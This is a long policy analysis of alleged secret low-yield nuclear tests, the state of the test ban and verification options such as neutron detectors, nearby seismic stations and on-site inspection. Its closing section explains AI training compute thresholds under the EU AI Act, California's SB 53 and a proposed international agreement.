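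That judgement is now 24 years old, and China's arsenal has changed since then. The 2002 study counted about 20 intercontinental missiles in fixed sites, while Ford cites American projections of about 1,500 deployed strategic warheads by 2035. A larger force gives China more reason to want warheads that are lighter or use less plutonium, and the Academy thought further testing might provide both. But it expected such improvements to come mainly from tests well above the yields a state could hide, and it believed China could greatly expand its arsenal with warheads it had already tested.

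## Whether unproven cheating weakens the test ban

Tests small enough to hide seem to bring only modest gains to the states that conduct them, so their main harm may be to the ban itself. A ban on nuclear explosions works partly because each government expects the others to observe it, and suspected cheating that nobody can prove could weaken that expectation in several ways. The accused state may remain under suspicion for decades. Its rivals may relax their own standard to match what they think it is doing, or prepare to test in case it tests openly. Officials may also come to treat the ban as covering only explosions that others can detect.

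### From Russia's withdrawal to the American deadline of 2028

In November 2023 President Putin signed the law that withdrew Russia's ratification. Russian officials said they needed to "maintain parity" with the United States, according to Lynn Rusten's brief for the Deep Cuts Commission. So the reason they gave was America's legal position rather than any secret American test.

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Putin had just announced tests of two new delivery systems, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. In their podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025), Lewis and Stein point out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that it does so in many different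 ways. Trump might have meant missile flights, laboratory experiments or explosions, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify which.

Within days Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the order meant system tests and "non-critical" tests. Putin told his military to develop options for resuming nuclear tests, while his spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States tested. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw's remarks on an "equal basis" left open the possibility of low-yield explosions, which Wright had seemed to rule out.

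Kimball reports that an internal NNSA planning document from the same month calls for carrying out the president's directive on "testing of the U.S. nuclear deterrent" before the end of 2028. That wording is as vague as the directive, so the agency could claim to have met the deadline with more subcritical experiments.

| Date | Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Russia withdraws its ratification | Still withdrawn; Russia remains a signatory |
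| October 2025 | Trump orders testing "on an equal basis" | Stands; the White House had still not defined it in October |
| Autumn 2025 | Wright says the order does not mean nuclear explosions | Never formally retracted, but other officials have left explosions open |
| Autumn 2025 | Putin orders options for resuming tests | No announced decision to test; Moscow says it will not go first |
| February 2026 | Yeaw discusses low-yield tests | In August he was still defending preparations for explosive tests |
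| February 2026 | NNSA plans to carry out the directive by the end of 2028 | Two years remain; no announced explosive test |

### A charge that nobody can settle

The United States has suspected Russia of secret nuclear tests for at least 25 years. Such a charge can persist indefinitely because Russia cannot easily clear itself without admitting inspectors, and the United States cannot prove its case in public without exposing its sources.

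The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 to limit nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, faced a similar dispute. In an article collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, Michael Krepon recalls that the treaty was stuck in the Senate during the Reagan administration amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

Part of the trouble was that American analysts had based their yield formula on tests in Nevada, where the geology makes an explosion's seismic waves weaker than at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. By the National Academies' figures for the two sites, a lawful 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1. The Nevada formula would put its yield at about 420 kilotons, nearly three times the limit. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, two years after each country had let the other measure an explosion at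 its test site.

It is harder to show that the charge against Russia has harmed the present treaty to a comparable degree. The Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999, and the first Trump administration gave up on ratification in 2018, a year before American intelligence made its accusation public. But critics in the 1999 debate argued against the treaty on the grounds that cheating could be undetectable, long before any official named a violation.

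### Matching a suspected rival

Yeaw and Christopher Ford want the United States to be free to match its rivals, but other officials with the same suspicions have chosen differently. The United States has suspected its rivals for years without starting small supercritical tests of its own. The Biden administration accepted that Russia had carried out such experiments, yet it supported the treaty, kept the moratorium, and proposed that the powers measure one another's experiments. How a government responds to its suspicions depends a good deal on whether it already wanted the treaty.

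Russia and the United States have visibly matched each other in legal commitments and threats. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty to match the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it. Trump promised to test as others do, and Putin promised to test if the United States does. Each leader presents his step as a reply, so either could set off a round of tests while believing that the other had started it. In August 2026 Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, warned of "reciprocal tests" and told the General Assembly that even contemplating a resumption was dangerous, The Korea Times reported.

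A country that secretly matched another's suspected tests would leave little public evidence. Kimball thinks the Nevada laboratory where American scientists conduct subcritical experiments could also be used for a hydronuclear experiment. There is no public evidence that the United States has conducted one since its moratorium began, but Moscow cannot confirm that it hasn't.

### Preparing in case another state tests

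The United States, Russia and China each maintain a programme that would let them resume testing, according to Rusten. CNN reported in autumn 2023 that satellite pictures showed new tunnels, roads and storage buildings across the three countries' test sites.

According to Kimball, the Energy Department and the directors of the American weapons laboratories have said they could hold a limited test, as a signal or a response to another country's test, 6 to 10 months after an order. A fully instrumented test to investigate a possible fault in the stockpile might take 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new kind of weapon up to 60 months.

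By these figures, if Trump gave the order in December 2026, the laboratories could hold a signalling test between June and October 2027. A fully instrumented test would be ready in December 2028 at the earliest, and one for a new weapon perhaps not until the end of 2031. So if the agency does intend a nuclear explosion by its 2028 deadline, a signalling test would be the easiest to arrange, but it would teach the agency's scientists the least.

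The Threshold Test Ban Treaty also requires the United States to give Russia 200 days' notice of a test, and the State Department reads this as applying even to a very small one. For a test on the last day of 2028, notice would be due in mid-June, giving Russia more than six months to prepare the reply it has promised or to negotiate.

Preparing to test does not break the ban and may support it, since a state gains less from testing first if its rivals can follow within a year. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a state is taking a precaution or planning a test. Rusten warns that work at the three sites could lead others to suspect secret tests, which would give everyone more reason to prepare. Of all the ways suspicion might erode the ban, this one has the clearest support in recent events, because Putin gave his order in direct response to Trump's. But CNN reported the building work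 two years before Trump's directive, so the general rivalry among the three powers probably explains more of it than any particular charge.

### A ban on detectable tests

Russian laboratory experts reportedly held in the 1990s that anything "undetectable" was allowed. If governments adopted that view, the permitted yield would depend on where a state tested. It could explode about 15 tons at well-monitored Novaya Zemlya, and up to about 500 tons in places where the monitoring network is weaker. Testing in a cavity would raise both figures. Countries with large, remote territories would have an advantage, and each new seismic station would change the limit without anyone agreeing to it. Governments also would not know exactly where the limit lay, because the United States keeps the full capability of its own instruments secret.

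No government publicly defends this reading. Even the accusers hold Russia and China to a zero-yield standard, which the three Western nuclear powers reaffirmed in their May 2026 statement.

In practice, small violations may not lead automatically to large ones. If Russia has carried out hydronuclear experiments since 1996, its weapon scientists have in effect been bound only by a ban on detectable tests for most of the treaty's history. Yet there is no sign that they moved on to explosions of tens or hundreds of tons. The Chinese case would be a counterexample if the American charge is true.

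Even a ban that stopped only detectable tests would constrain new nuclear states, which would probably have to hold such tests to develop compact or thermonuclear warheads. A simpler bomb may not need a test, since the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, therefore overstated the need for testing when he told reporters in April 2026, according to Newsday, that any state developing a nuclear weapon would need to test it and that everyone would know.

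### The evidence that the ban holds

No government has acknowledged a nuclear explosion since North Korea's test of September 2017, more than nine years ago. This is the longest such pause since 1945. The previous record was about eight and a half years, between Pakistan's last test in May 1998 and North Korea's first in October 2006. The current pause has continued since Russia withdrew its ratification and for more than a year after Trump's directive.

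Restraint is partly a matter of convenience for the United States and Russia, because both can draw on hundreds of past tests. India and Pakistan provide better evidence that political consequences still discourage testing. They have held only a handful of tests, could learn a great deal from more, and have not signed the treaty, yet neither has tested since 1998.

Governments also continue to endorse the ban. In autumn 2025 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 168 to 1 for a resolution supporting the treaty and its entry into force. India, Mauritius and Syria abstained. The United States, which had abstained during Trump's first term, cast the only vote against, according to the news agency IPS (2025). American diplomats said that several paragraphs conflicted with US policy or with an ongoing review of it.

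The George W. Bush administration also voted against the annual resolution in several years, though Rusten calls this the first American vote against it. That administration kept the testing moratorium, so a vote against the resolution is a poor predictor of a test.

The 168 votes in favour are not a very strong sign either. Russia voted yes two years after withdrawing its ratification. China and Israel, which have never ratified, also voted yes, as did Pakistan, which has never signed. Voting yes required no sacrifice or new commitment from these governments. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 was a more binding step, but Tonga would not have tested a nuclear weapon anyway.

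The change in Washington's position is more telling. In September 2016 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2310, sponsored by 42 countries, which urged the remaining states to ratify the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). The United States could have vetoed the resolution but did not, and nine years later it was the only country to oppose a similar appeal.

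Support for the test ban may have changed since then, but the General Assembly's December 2026 vote on a different text is little evidence either way. Japan's Foreign Ministry announced that the country's yearly resolution on eliminating nuclear weapons had passed by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions. That resolution covers nuclear disarmament as a whole, so a state might oppose it for reasons unrelated to testing.

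### What the denials show

Russia and China deny that they have tested. Neither has said that it held small tests and had the right to. Lawyers have long distinguished between denying an act and justifying it. The International Court of Justice reasoned in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct as an exception to it, even if the defence is bad. A state that denies the conduct altogether seems to confirm the rule at least as strongly.

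But Russia and China may have other reasons for denying the charges. They may simply be telling the truth. If they have tested secretly, they may want to protect a technical secret or avoid provoking an American test. Beijing says that Washington is looking for a pretext to test, and an admission would supply one. Still, a government needs a pretext only if testing without one would hurt it in some way, so even this motive for lying exists only if the norm has some force.

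Russia's conduct in 2023 is more informative than its denials alone. Both houses of parliament voted to withdraw Russia's ratification of the treaty, and Putin signed the law in public. Moscow was evidently willing to accept criticism for this formal step away from the treaty. But it has never said that it would test first, and Newsday quotes deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov promising after Trump's directive that it would not. Russian leaders apparently expect a test to do them much more harm than the change in their legal status did.

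If a norm were in serious decline, some people would probably defend the forbidden act openly, and those who come closest to doing so today are American. But Ford and Yeaw present small American tests as a response to other countries' violations, so they still treat zero yield as normal. This commitment is weaker than the one American governments made from 1995 onwards, because it depends on beliefs about what rivals are doing.

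### Damage from cheating and damage from accusation

If Russia began hydronuclear experiments soon after signing the treaty, the experiments did little visible harm to the ban for more than twenty years. American newspapers reported the suspicion in 2001 and 2002, and no state tested in response. France and Britain, which had ratified the treaty in 1998, did not reconsider.

The setbacks since 2023 mostly have other causes. Russian officials said they withdrew because the United States had failed to ratify, and at the time the war in Ukraine had led some Russian commentators to demand a test as a warning to the West. In 2020, American officials reportedly discussed a nuclear test to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms control talks, which is a reason to test whether or not anyone has cheated. Trump's directive rested partly on his claim that Russia and China were testing. But he issued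 it after Putin's announcements about the missile and the torpedo, and more than three months before the State Department published its specific charge against China.

The public record supports the view that accusations have damaged the ban more than cheating has, but only when officials paired them with a threat to test. The Biden administration repeated the charge against Russia in its yearly reports but did not threaten to test, and no one has linked any Russian preparations to those reports. After Trump combined an accusation with a threat, Putin ordered his military to prepare options. By September 2026, Kommersant was reporting that the American approach had put the voluntary moratorium in question.

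This comparison is somewhat unfair to the accusers, because outsiders cannot see the harm done by secret tests. Russian or Chinese designers may have learned things that will matter later. If the United States eventually tests in response to real violations, the violators will share the blame. Staying silent would also have been risky, because a state that cheats without drawing complaints has little reason to stop and might try something larger.

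An accusation can also lead to negotiation. Yeaw presented his ideas on nuclear testing at an American event at the United Nations on 8 October 2026, in a week when the five nuclear powers were reportedly meeting in New York. Two days earlier, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, had reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites. Such visits might help settle what happened at Lop Nur if they included the test tunnels there, but not if they were limited to missile bases.

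## Measurements and inspections that could settle the charges

Inspectors could not tell by looking at a test tunnel whether scientists had conducted a banned experiment there, because permitted experiments use much the same equipment. They would need instruments, and the right instrument depends on the size of the alleged test and how long ago it happened.

| Alleged test | Useful measurement | Where | What it would leave open |
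|---|---|---|---|
| A future experiment of grams to kilograms | Neutron and gamma-ray detectors | Within a few metres, underground | Whether the host holds other experiments without observers |
| A similar experiment in the past year | Gamma rays from the debris | Just outside the containment vessel | Whether the host has shown the right vessel |
| A future explosion of tons to hundreds of tons | Extra seismic stations | Within a few hundred kilometres, on several sides | Whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical |
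| An explosion in recent weeks | On-site inspection | The ground above and around it | A good deal, if inspectors find nothing |
| The alleged Chinese test of June 2020 | Drilling for old debris | The cavity itself | Where to drill |

### Neutron detectors beside the experiment

In a very small test, the seismic signal from the chemical explosive masks the signal from the nuclear energy. But chemical explosives give off no neutrons, so a detector close to the experiment could count the neutrons from fission. The detector would have to be in the tunnel, since a few metres of rock absorb nearly all the radiation.

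In *Transparency Measures for Subcritical Experiments Under the CTBT*, Jones and von Hippel (1997) calculated how many neutrons would reach a detector 2 metres from a hydronuclear experiment. An experiment with a yield equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, which the United States once wanted to allow, involves about 3 × 10¹⁷ fissions. Roughly one neutron escapes per fission, so about 600 billion would cross each square centimetre of the detector.

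The calculation for the permitted case generously assumed that 7.5 kilograms of plutonium stayed exactly at k = 1 for a millionth of a second, about a hundred neutron generations, while an outside source fired 100 million neutrons to start the reaction. Even then, only 38 neutrons per square centimetre would reach the detector, about 16 billion times fewer than in the hydronuclear case. The yield would be about a tenth of a microgram of TNT.

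A cheating host could try to hide this difference with shielding. Jones and von Hippel simulated several materials by computer. Half a metre of the best one weakened the neutron signal about 40,000-fold, which is far too little to disguise a yield of 1.8 kilograms. A better shield might just disguise a yield of one gram, though they thought a violation of that size would be difficult to hide.

The host could also cut the detector's power, swap its signal or move the experiment further away. Jones and von Hippel suggested a battery-powered device to record any power cut, a regular test signal sent along the cable, and seismic sensors in the corridor to check where the explosion took place. If the blast might destroy the detector, inspectors could leave a piece of metal or film nearby and measure afterwards how much radiation it had absorbed.

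A neutron count gives an experiment's yield, but the American standard depends on whether the reaction sustained itself. The yield also depends on how many neutrons start the reaction, so a subcritical experiment with a powerful neutron source can release more energy than a slightly supercritical one with a weak source. Jones and von Hippel noted that a pulsed reactor could supply up to a million times more neutrons than the source they assumed, which would raise their yield limit for a permitted experiment to about a tenth of a gram.

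A later estimate leaves a wider range of yields ambiguous. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a yield above a few tens of grams is unambiguously supercritical. By that standard, inspectors could not identify a hydronuclear experiment of a few grams from its yield alone. They could narrow the ambiguous range if the host let them check the strength of the neutron source.

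### Protecting warhead secrets

A fast detector could avoid this problem by counting the neutrons over time. If their number grows after the source has stopped firing, the reaction is supercritical. But the growth rate depends on the mass, density and composition of the plutonium, so a foreign expert could learn something about a warhead from the same measurements.

One remedy could be a sealed device that compares the measurement with an agreed limit and shows inspectors only a yes or no. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues similarly distinguish estimating a yield, which the host may consider secret, from checking whether it exceeds a threshold. But both governments would have to trust the device. The host would worry that it secretly recorded more, and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it.

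### Reading the debris afterwards

Inspectors might be able to estimate an experiment's yield afterward, without having been present. Fission leaves radioactive products in the containment vessel, and some of their gamma rays pass through its steel wall. Each product emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector outside can distinguish them from those of the leftover plutonium and compare their strengths. A higher ratio of fission-product to plutonium gamma rays generally means a higher yield.

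The ratio also depends on the amount of plutonium used, the thickness of the vessel and the time since the experiment, all of which the host may keep secret. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues therefore simulated 66 million readings with different combinations of these factors and trained software to estimate the yield without being given them. For yields between 1 gram and 100 kilograms, and readings taken a month to a year after the test, the estimates were wrong by 12 per cent on average.

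The software made most of its mistakes near whatever limit the researchers set. With a limit of 10 kilograms, it passed 2 per cent of 13-kilogram tests as compliant and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of 9-kilogram tests. These figures all come from simulated vessels, and results from a real one might differ. *Verification technologies for the zero-yield standard*, a poster by de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and colleagues, says inspectors have no established method for checking zero yield in very small tests.

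Readings of this kind could help a government clear itself of a recent charge if it had kept the vessel. But inspectors would need seals or continuous records to be sure the host hadn't substituted a vessel from a permitted experiment.

### The American offer of 2023

According to Kimball, campaigners proposed measures at the test sites in 2005, and some governments dismissed the idea as premature. The United States took it up in 2023. In *Remarks by NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at the CTBT* (2023), delivered at a science conference, Hruby said that Washington was open to a system in which countries would use radiation detectors to observe one another's subcritical experiments, and she invited Russia and China to take part. She also said her agency was considering live video of its experiments and hoped eventually to let observers watch from a control room and keep track of the detection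 equipment.

The offer was reciprocal, so it would have exposed American work too. That matters because Moscow has some reason to suspect the Nevada laboratory now used for subcritical experiments, even without evidence of a forbidden experiment there. Jones and von Hippel point out that the laboratory was originally designed for hydronuclear tests.

Kimball reported that talks on the offer had not begun by late 2023. American laboratories have continued to study how to make the measurements in Nevada, according to the Arms Control Association.

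Observers and detectors at declared experiments would miss any forbidden experiments that a government held in another tunnel. They would still make cheating more awkward, because the government would need a second set of facilities and staff who kept quiet about them. They would also help an honest government answer suspicions about a particular building.

### Seismic stations closer to the test sites

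Kimball proposes voluntary seismic stations on or near the former test ranges in Russia, China and the United States to detect explosions equivalent to tons of TNT or more. The CTBTO or another independent body would run them.

A seismic station closer to Lop Nur could detect much smaller explosions. Makanchi, the station that recorded the alleged Chinese test, is about 720 kilometres from the site. If seismic waves weakened only in proportion to distance, a station 72 kilometres from the site would record them ten times as strongly. That difference is one unit of magnitude, so a station with similar background noise could detect an explosion 10 to 20 times smaller. The advantage of a nearby station is even greater because rock also absorbs some of the waves' energy, particularly at high frequencies.

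Several stations around a site would also help to locate and identify an event. Compressional waves travel through the crust at roughly 6 kilometres a second, so a timing error of a tenth of a second corresponds to a distance error of only about 600 metres. Recordings from different sides would make it harder to mistake an earthquake for an explosion.

Locating seismic events more accurately would clear innocent states as well as expose guilty ones. In January 1996 a Norwegian seismic array detected a magnitude 2.5 event near Novaya Zemlya, and an American official told the Washington Times that many at the Pentagon had few doubts that Russia had tested. Jones and von Hippel report that seismologists later identified the event as an undersea earthquake.

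The stations' data could not show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, so governments would also need to announce their chemical explosions and let others observe them. The treaty encourages states to report single chemical explosions of 300 tons or more, but the tremor of June 2020 could have come from an explosion of about 5 tons. Hruby said the United States notifies the CTBTO and regional seismic networks of its chemical explosions in Nevada and has invited foreign observers to some of them.

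### What an on-site inspection can find

Once the test ban treaty is in force, any party may request an inspection of a suspicious event. An Executive Council of 51 member states must vote on the request within 96 hours. At least 30 members must vote yes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no; the accused state has no veto. China insisted on this threshold in the last weeks of the negotiations, when the draft required a simple majority of 26.

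An inspection request can use evidence from the monitoring network and from a country's own technical means, such as satellites. An informant's report may not qualify, which could be a problem for charges that rest on secret intelligence. If the council agrees, inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. They may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, and no two points in the area may be more than 50 kilometres apart. The inspected state can restrict access to sensitive places but must make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions by other means.

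Inspectors would begin with evidence that disappears quickly. Rock around a fresh explosion cavity cracks and settles, causing small aftershocks that portable seismometers can record for days or weeks. Inspectors would also sample gas seeping to the surface for xenon and for argon-37, which forms when neutrons strike calcium in the rock. They would search from the air and on the ground for cracks, disturbed soil, and cables or other traces of recent work.

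Later they could use radar, magnetic measurements and electrical surveys to search for a cavity or buried equipment. Drilling into the cavity for radioactive debris would give the clearest proof, but it is expensive and needs separate approval from a majority of the council. Radioactive decay sets how long each trace remains useful:

| Trace | Half-life | Left after 6 days | Left after 60 days | Left from June 2020 in December 2026 |
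|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 45% | 0.03% | None |
| Argon-37 | 35 days | 89% | 30% | None |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | Nearly all | Nearly all | 86% |

An inspection is best suited to an explosion of at least several tons that the seismic network has already located. A hydronuclear experiment in an intact steel vessel would leave little gas, few if any aftershocks and no cavity to drill into. Inspectors would have to examine the vessel, which the host would probably call sensitive.

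### The exercise in Namibia

The CTBTO rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia's Erongo Region from 10 October to 20 November 2026. About 250 experts took part and shipped in 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The organisation held similar exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

The search area covered about 900 square kilometres, close to the treaty's maximum, and the exercise cost 150 million Namibian dollars (Hartman, 2026, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*). CTBTO head Robert Floyd told Kommersant that one team played the inspectors, while others played the inspected state and the countries that had requested the inspection. The organisers had planted physical evidence for the inspectors to find, but used no nuclear material. Russian experts took part.

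The exercise could show whether a large team can set up a base in a desert, search methodically and deal with a host that argues about access. It could not show how well inspectors would find real fission products from a small, well-contained test, or whether 30 governments would vote to inspect Russia or China.

### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

Joint measurement has helped to resolve a testing dispute before. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty from 1976, although neither had ratified it. Its protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests from each distinct geological area, to help calibrate seismic estimates. But the two sides had to exchange these data only once the treaty was ratified, so American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields without them.

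The American formula for estimating the size of a test from its seismic waves was based on tests in Nevada, and it made Soviet tests look too large. The upper part of the Earth's mantle is hot beneath Nevada and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the older, colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. American agencies corrected for some of this difference, but many seismologists outside the government thought the correction was too small.

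In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. His administration rejected the treaty because of doubts about verification, according to the Congressional Research Service, but began to negotiate new verification protocols in 1987. By then the CIA had revised its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. A private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had also arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic stations near the Kazakh site.

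The two governments then agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and American scientists went to Kazakhstan for another on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock it crushed the cable, and electrical pulses showed how quickly the cable was shortening. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the scientists could work out the yield. American officials put the error at about 30 per cent and thought estimates from distant seismic stations could be wrong by a factor of two.

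The measurement also helped with tests that had already taken place. In the formula that relates magnitude to yield, the constant a depends on the site, and one explosion of known yield is enough to estimate it. If the cable showed 100 kilotons and distant stations recorded magnitude 5.99, then with b = 0.77

a = 5.99 − 0.77 × log₁₀(100) = 4.45.

Seismologists could then apply the corrected formula to their old recordings. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with observing the limit. In 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that let each make on-site measurements of the other's tests above 50 kilotons, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

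### Why a limit of zero is harder to check

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union tested openly and disagreed only about the size of explosions that everyone could detect. A 20 per cent error in estimating the yield hardly mattered, since the Soviet Union would have gained little more from a 180-kiloton test than from a 150-kiloton one. A zero limit requires a government to show that it has held no forbidden experiment in any tunnel, and even a yield of a few grams breaks the rule.

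Old recordings also helped clear the accused in the 1980s. Hydronuclear experiments leave no such recordings, so a successful measurement at Novaya Zemlya next year would not show what happened there in 2003. The instruments would also have to be closer to weapon secrets than the cable used in 1988. That cable measured a shock wave in the rock outside the device, while a neutron detector responds to the plutonium itself.

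The precedent is still somewhat encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their hostility, admitted each other's scientists to their test sites before either had ratified the treaty in question. Making inspections wait for entry into force, as Berdennikov insists, is therefore a political choice.

### The diplomacy of 2026

The United States proposed "multilateral strategic stability talks" that would cover nuclear testing at the spring conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 29 April Sun Xiaobo, head of the disarmament department in China's Foreign Ministry, replied that China had "no interest" in them. He saw the proposal as an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament to other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

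France, Britain and the United States nevertheless supported the idea in their May statement, which suggested better detection of "tests of any yield" and advance notice of missile and space launches, among other measures. After the conference, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the conditions for a serious strategic dialogue were "currently fundamentally lacking". Both replies concerned the proposed talks in general, and neither government is known to have given a technical reason for refusing neutron measurements.

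China and Russia might still accept a narrower, technical agreement about test sites if Washington did not tie it to limits on their arsenals. France was due to take over the chair of the five powers' regular consultations in the summer. Its condition for any wider stability talks was that they take account of how much smaller the French and British arsenals are.

When the five powers reportedly met in New York in the week of 5 October, Kimball urged them to discuss neutron detectors and nearer seismic stations. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee on 16 October that states must honour their moratoria and that nobody should challenge the consensus on the test ban. His reported remarks included no offer of measurements. As of early December, no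 agreement to make them appears to be in place.

### What new measurements could add about June 2020

New detectors record only new events, so none of these arrangements could show whether China tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. A calibration blast like those of the 1980s might still narrow the possibilities. If China set off a chemical explosion of known size at Lop Nur, seismologists could compare the recording at Makanchi with the one from 2020. A close match would suggest that the 2020 tremor came from the test site. A poor match would be weaker evidence that it came from elsewhere, because an explosion in a cavity may produce a different signal. Neither result would show whether the 2020 event was nuclear.

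Drilling at Lop Nur could show whether China conducted a nuclear test there in 2020, since most of the caesium-137 from such a test would still be there. The site also contains debris from China's acknowledged tests, which ended in 1996, but a laboratory could tell the two apart by looking for ruthenium-106. This isotope has a half-life of about a year, so roughly 1 per cent of it would remain from a 2020 test and practically none from 1996.

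Inspectors would first have to find the cavity. The CTBTO's two location estimates for the event are about 60 kilometres apart, too far for a single inspection area to include both, and the test site is even further away. The treaty would probably not apply to an explosion that took place before it entered into force, so China would have to invite inspectors in to drill. Finding nothing in one tunnel would not rule out a test in another. In the meantime, governments that recorded the tremor at their own stations could publish those recordings, which might settle where it came from without a visit to Lop Nur.

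## AI training below or spread around a compute threshold

Some laws and proposed agreements on artificial intelligence set a numerical limit, as the old 150-kiloton treaty did for nuclear tests. They apply to a model once its developer has trained it with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says such a threshold works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored groups of chips and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Better algorithms and the reuse of existing models could make small training runs dangerous, and spreading training over many sites could make large groups of chips unnecessary.

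### What happens in a training run

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot contains billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets these numbers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips work through a batch of data, adjust the weights slightly so that the model fits the data better, and share the adjustment with one another. Then they start on the next batch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 of these weight updates.

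Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text or other data. They then move to post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software reinforces whatever led to better answers. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

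### Counting the operations

The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula based on the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at its peak. Chips average less than their peak speed during a training run, partly because they wait for data and for one another. The Commission assumes 50 per cent use in its examples and Epoch AI assumes 30 per cent in one estimate, so 40 per cent is a reasonable middle figure. At that rate, 1,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

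| Total FLOP | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ | 6 months | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 50 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | 500 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Someone who does not know how many chips a developer used can often estimate the training computation from the model's size and the amount of training data. For many language models, it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to calculate how to change the weights. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

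Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer who honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

### Two laws and a draft agreement

Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission may impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who do not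 comply.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing some deadlines and giving the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, had complained that the proposed amendment did not raise the "outdated" compute threshold.

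California enacted its own law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish basic information about each model they release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

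In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI for now, published a much stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

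Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and could use only approved techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

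| Rule | Threshold | Status | Effect above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Law | Duty to notify, test and reduce risks |
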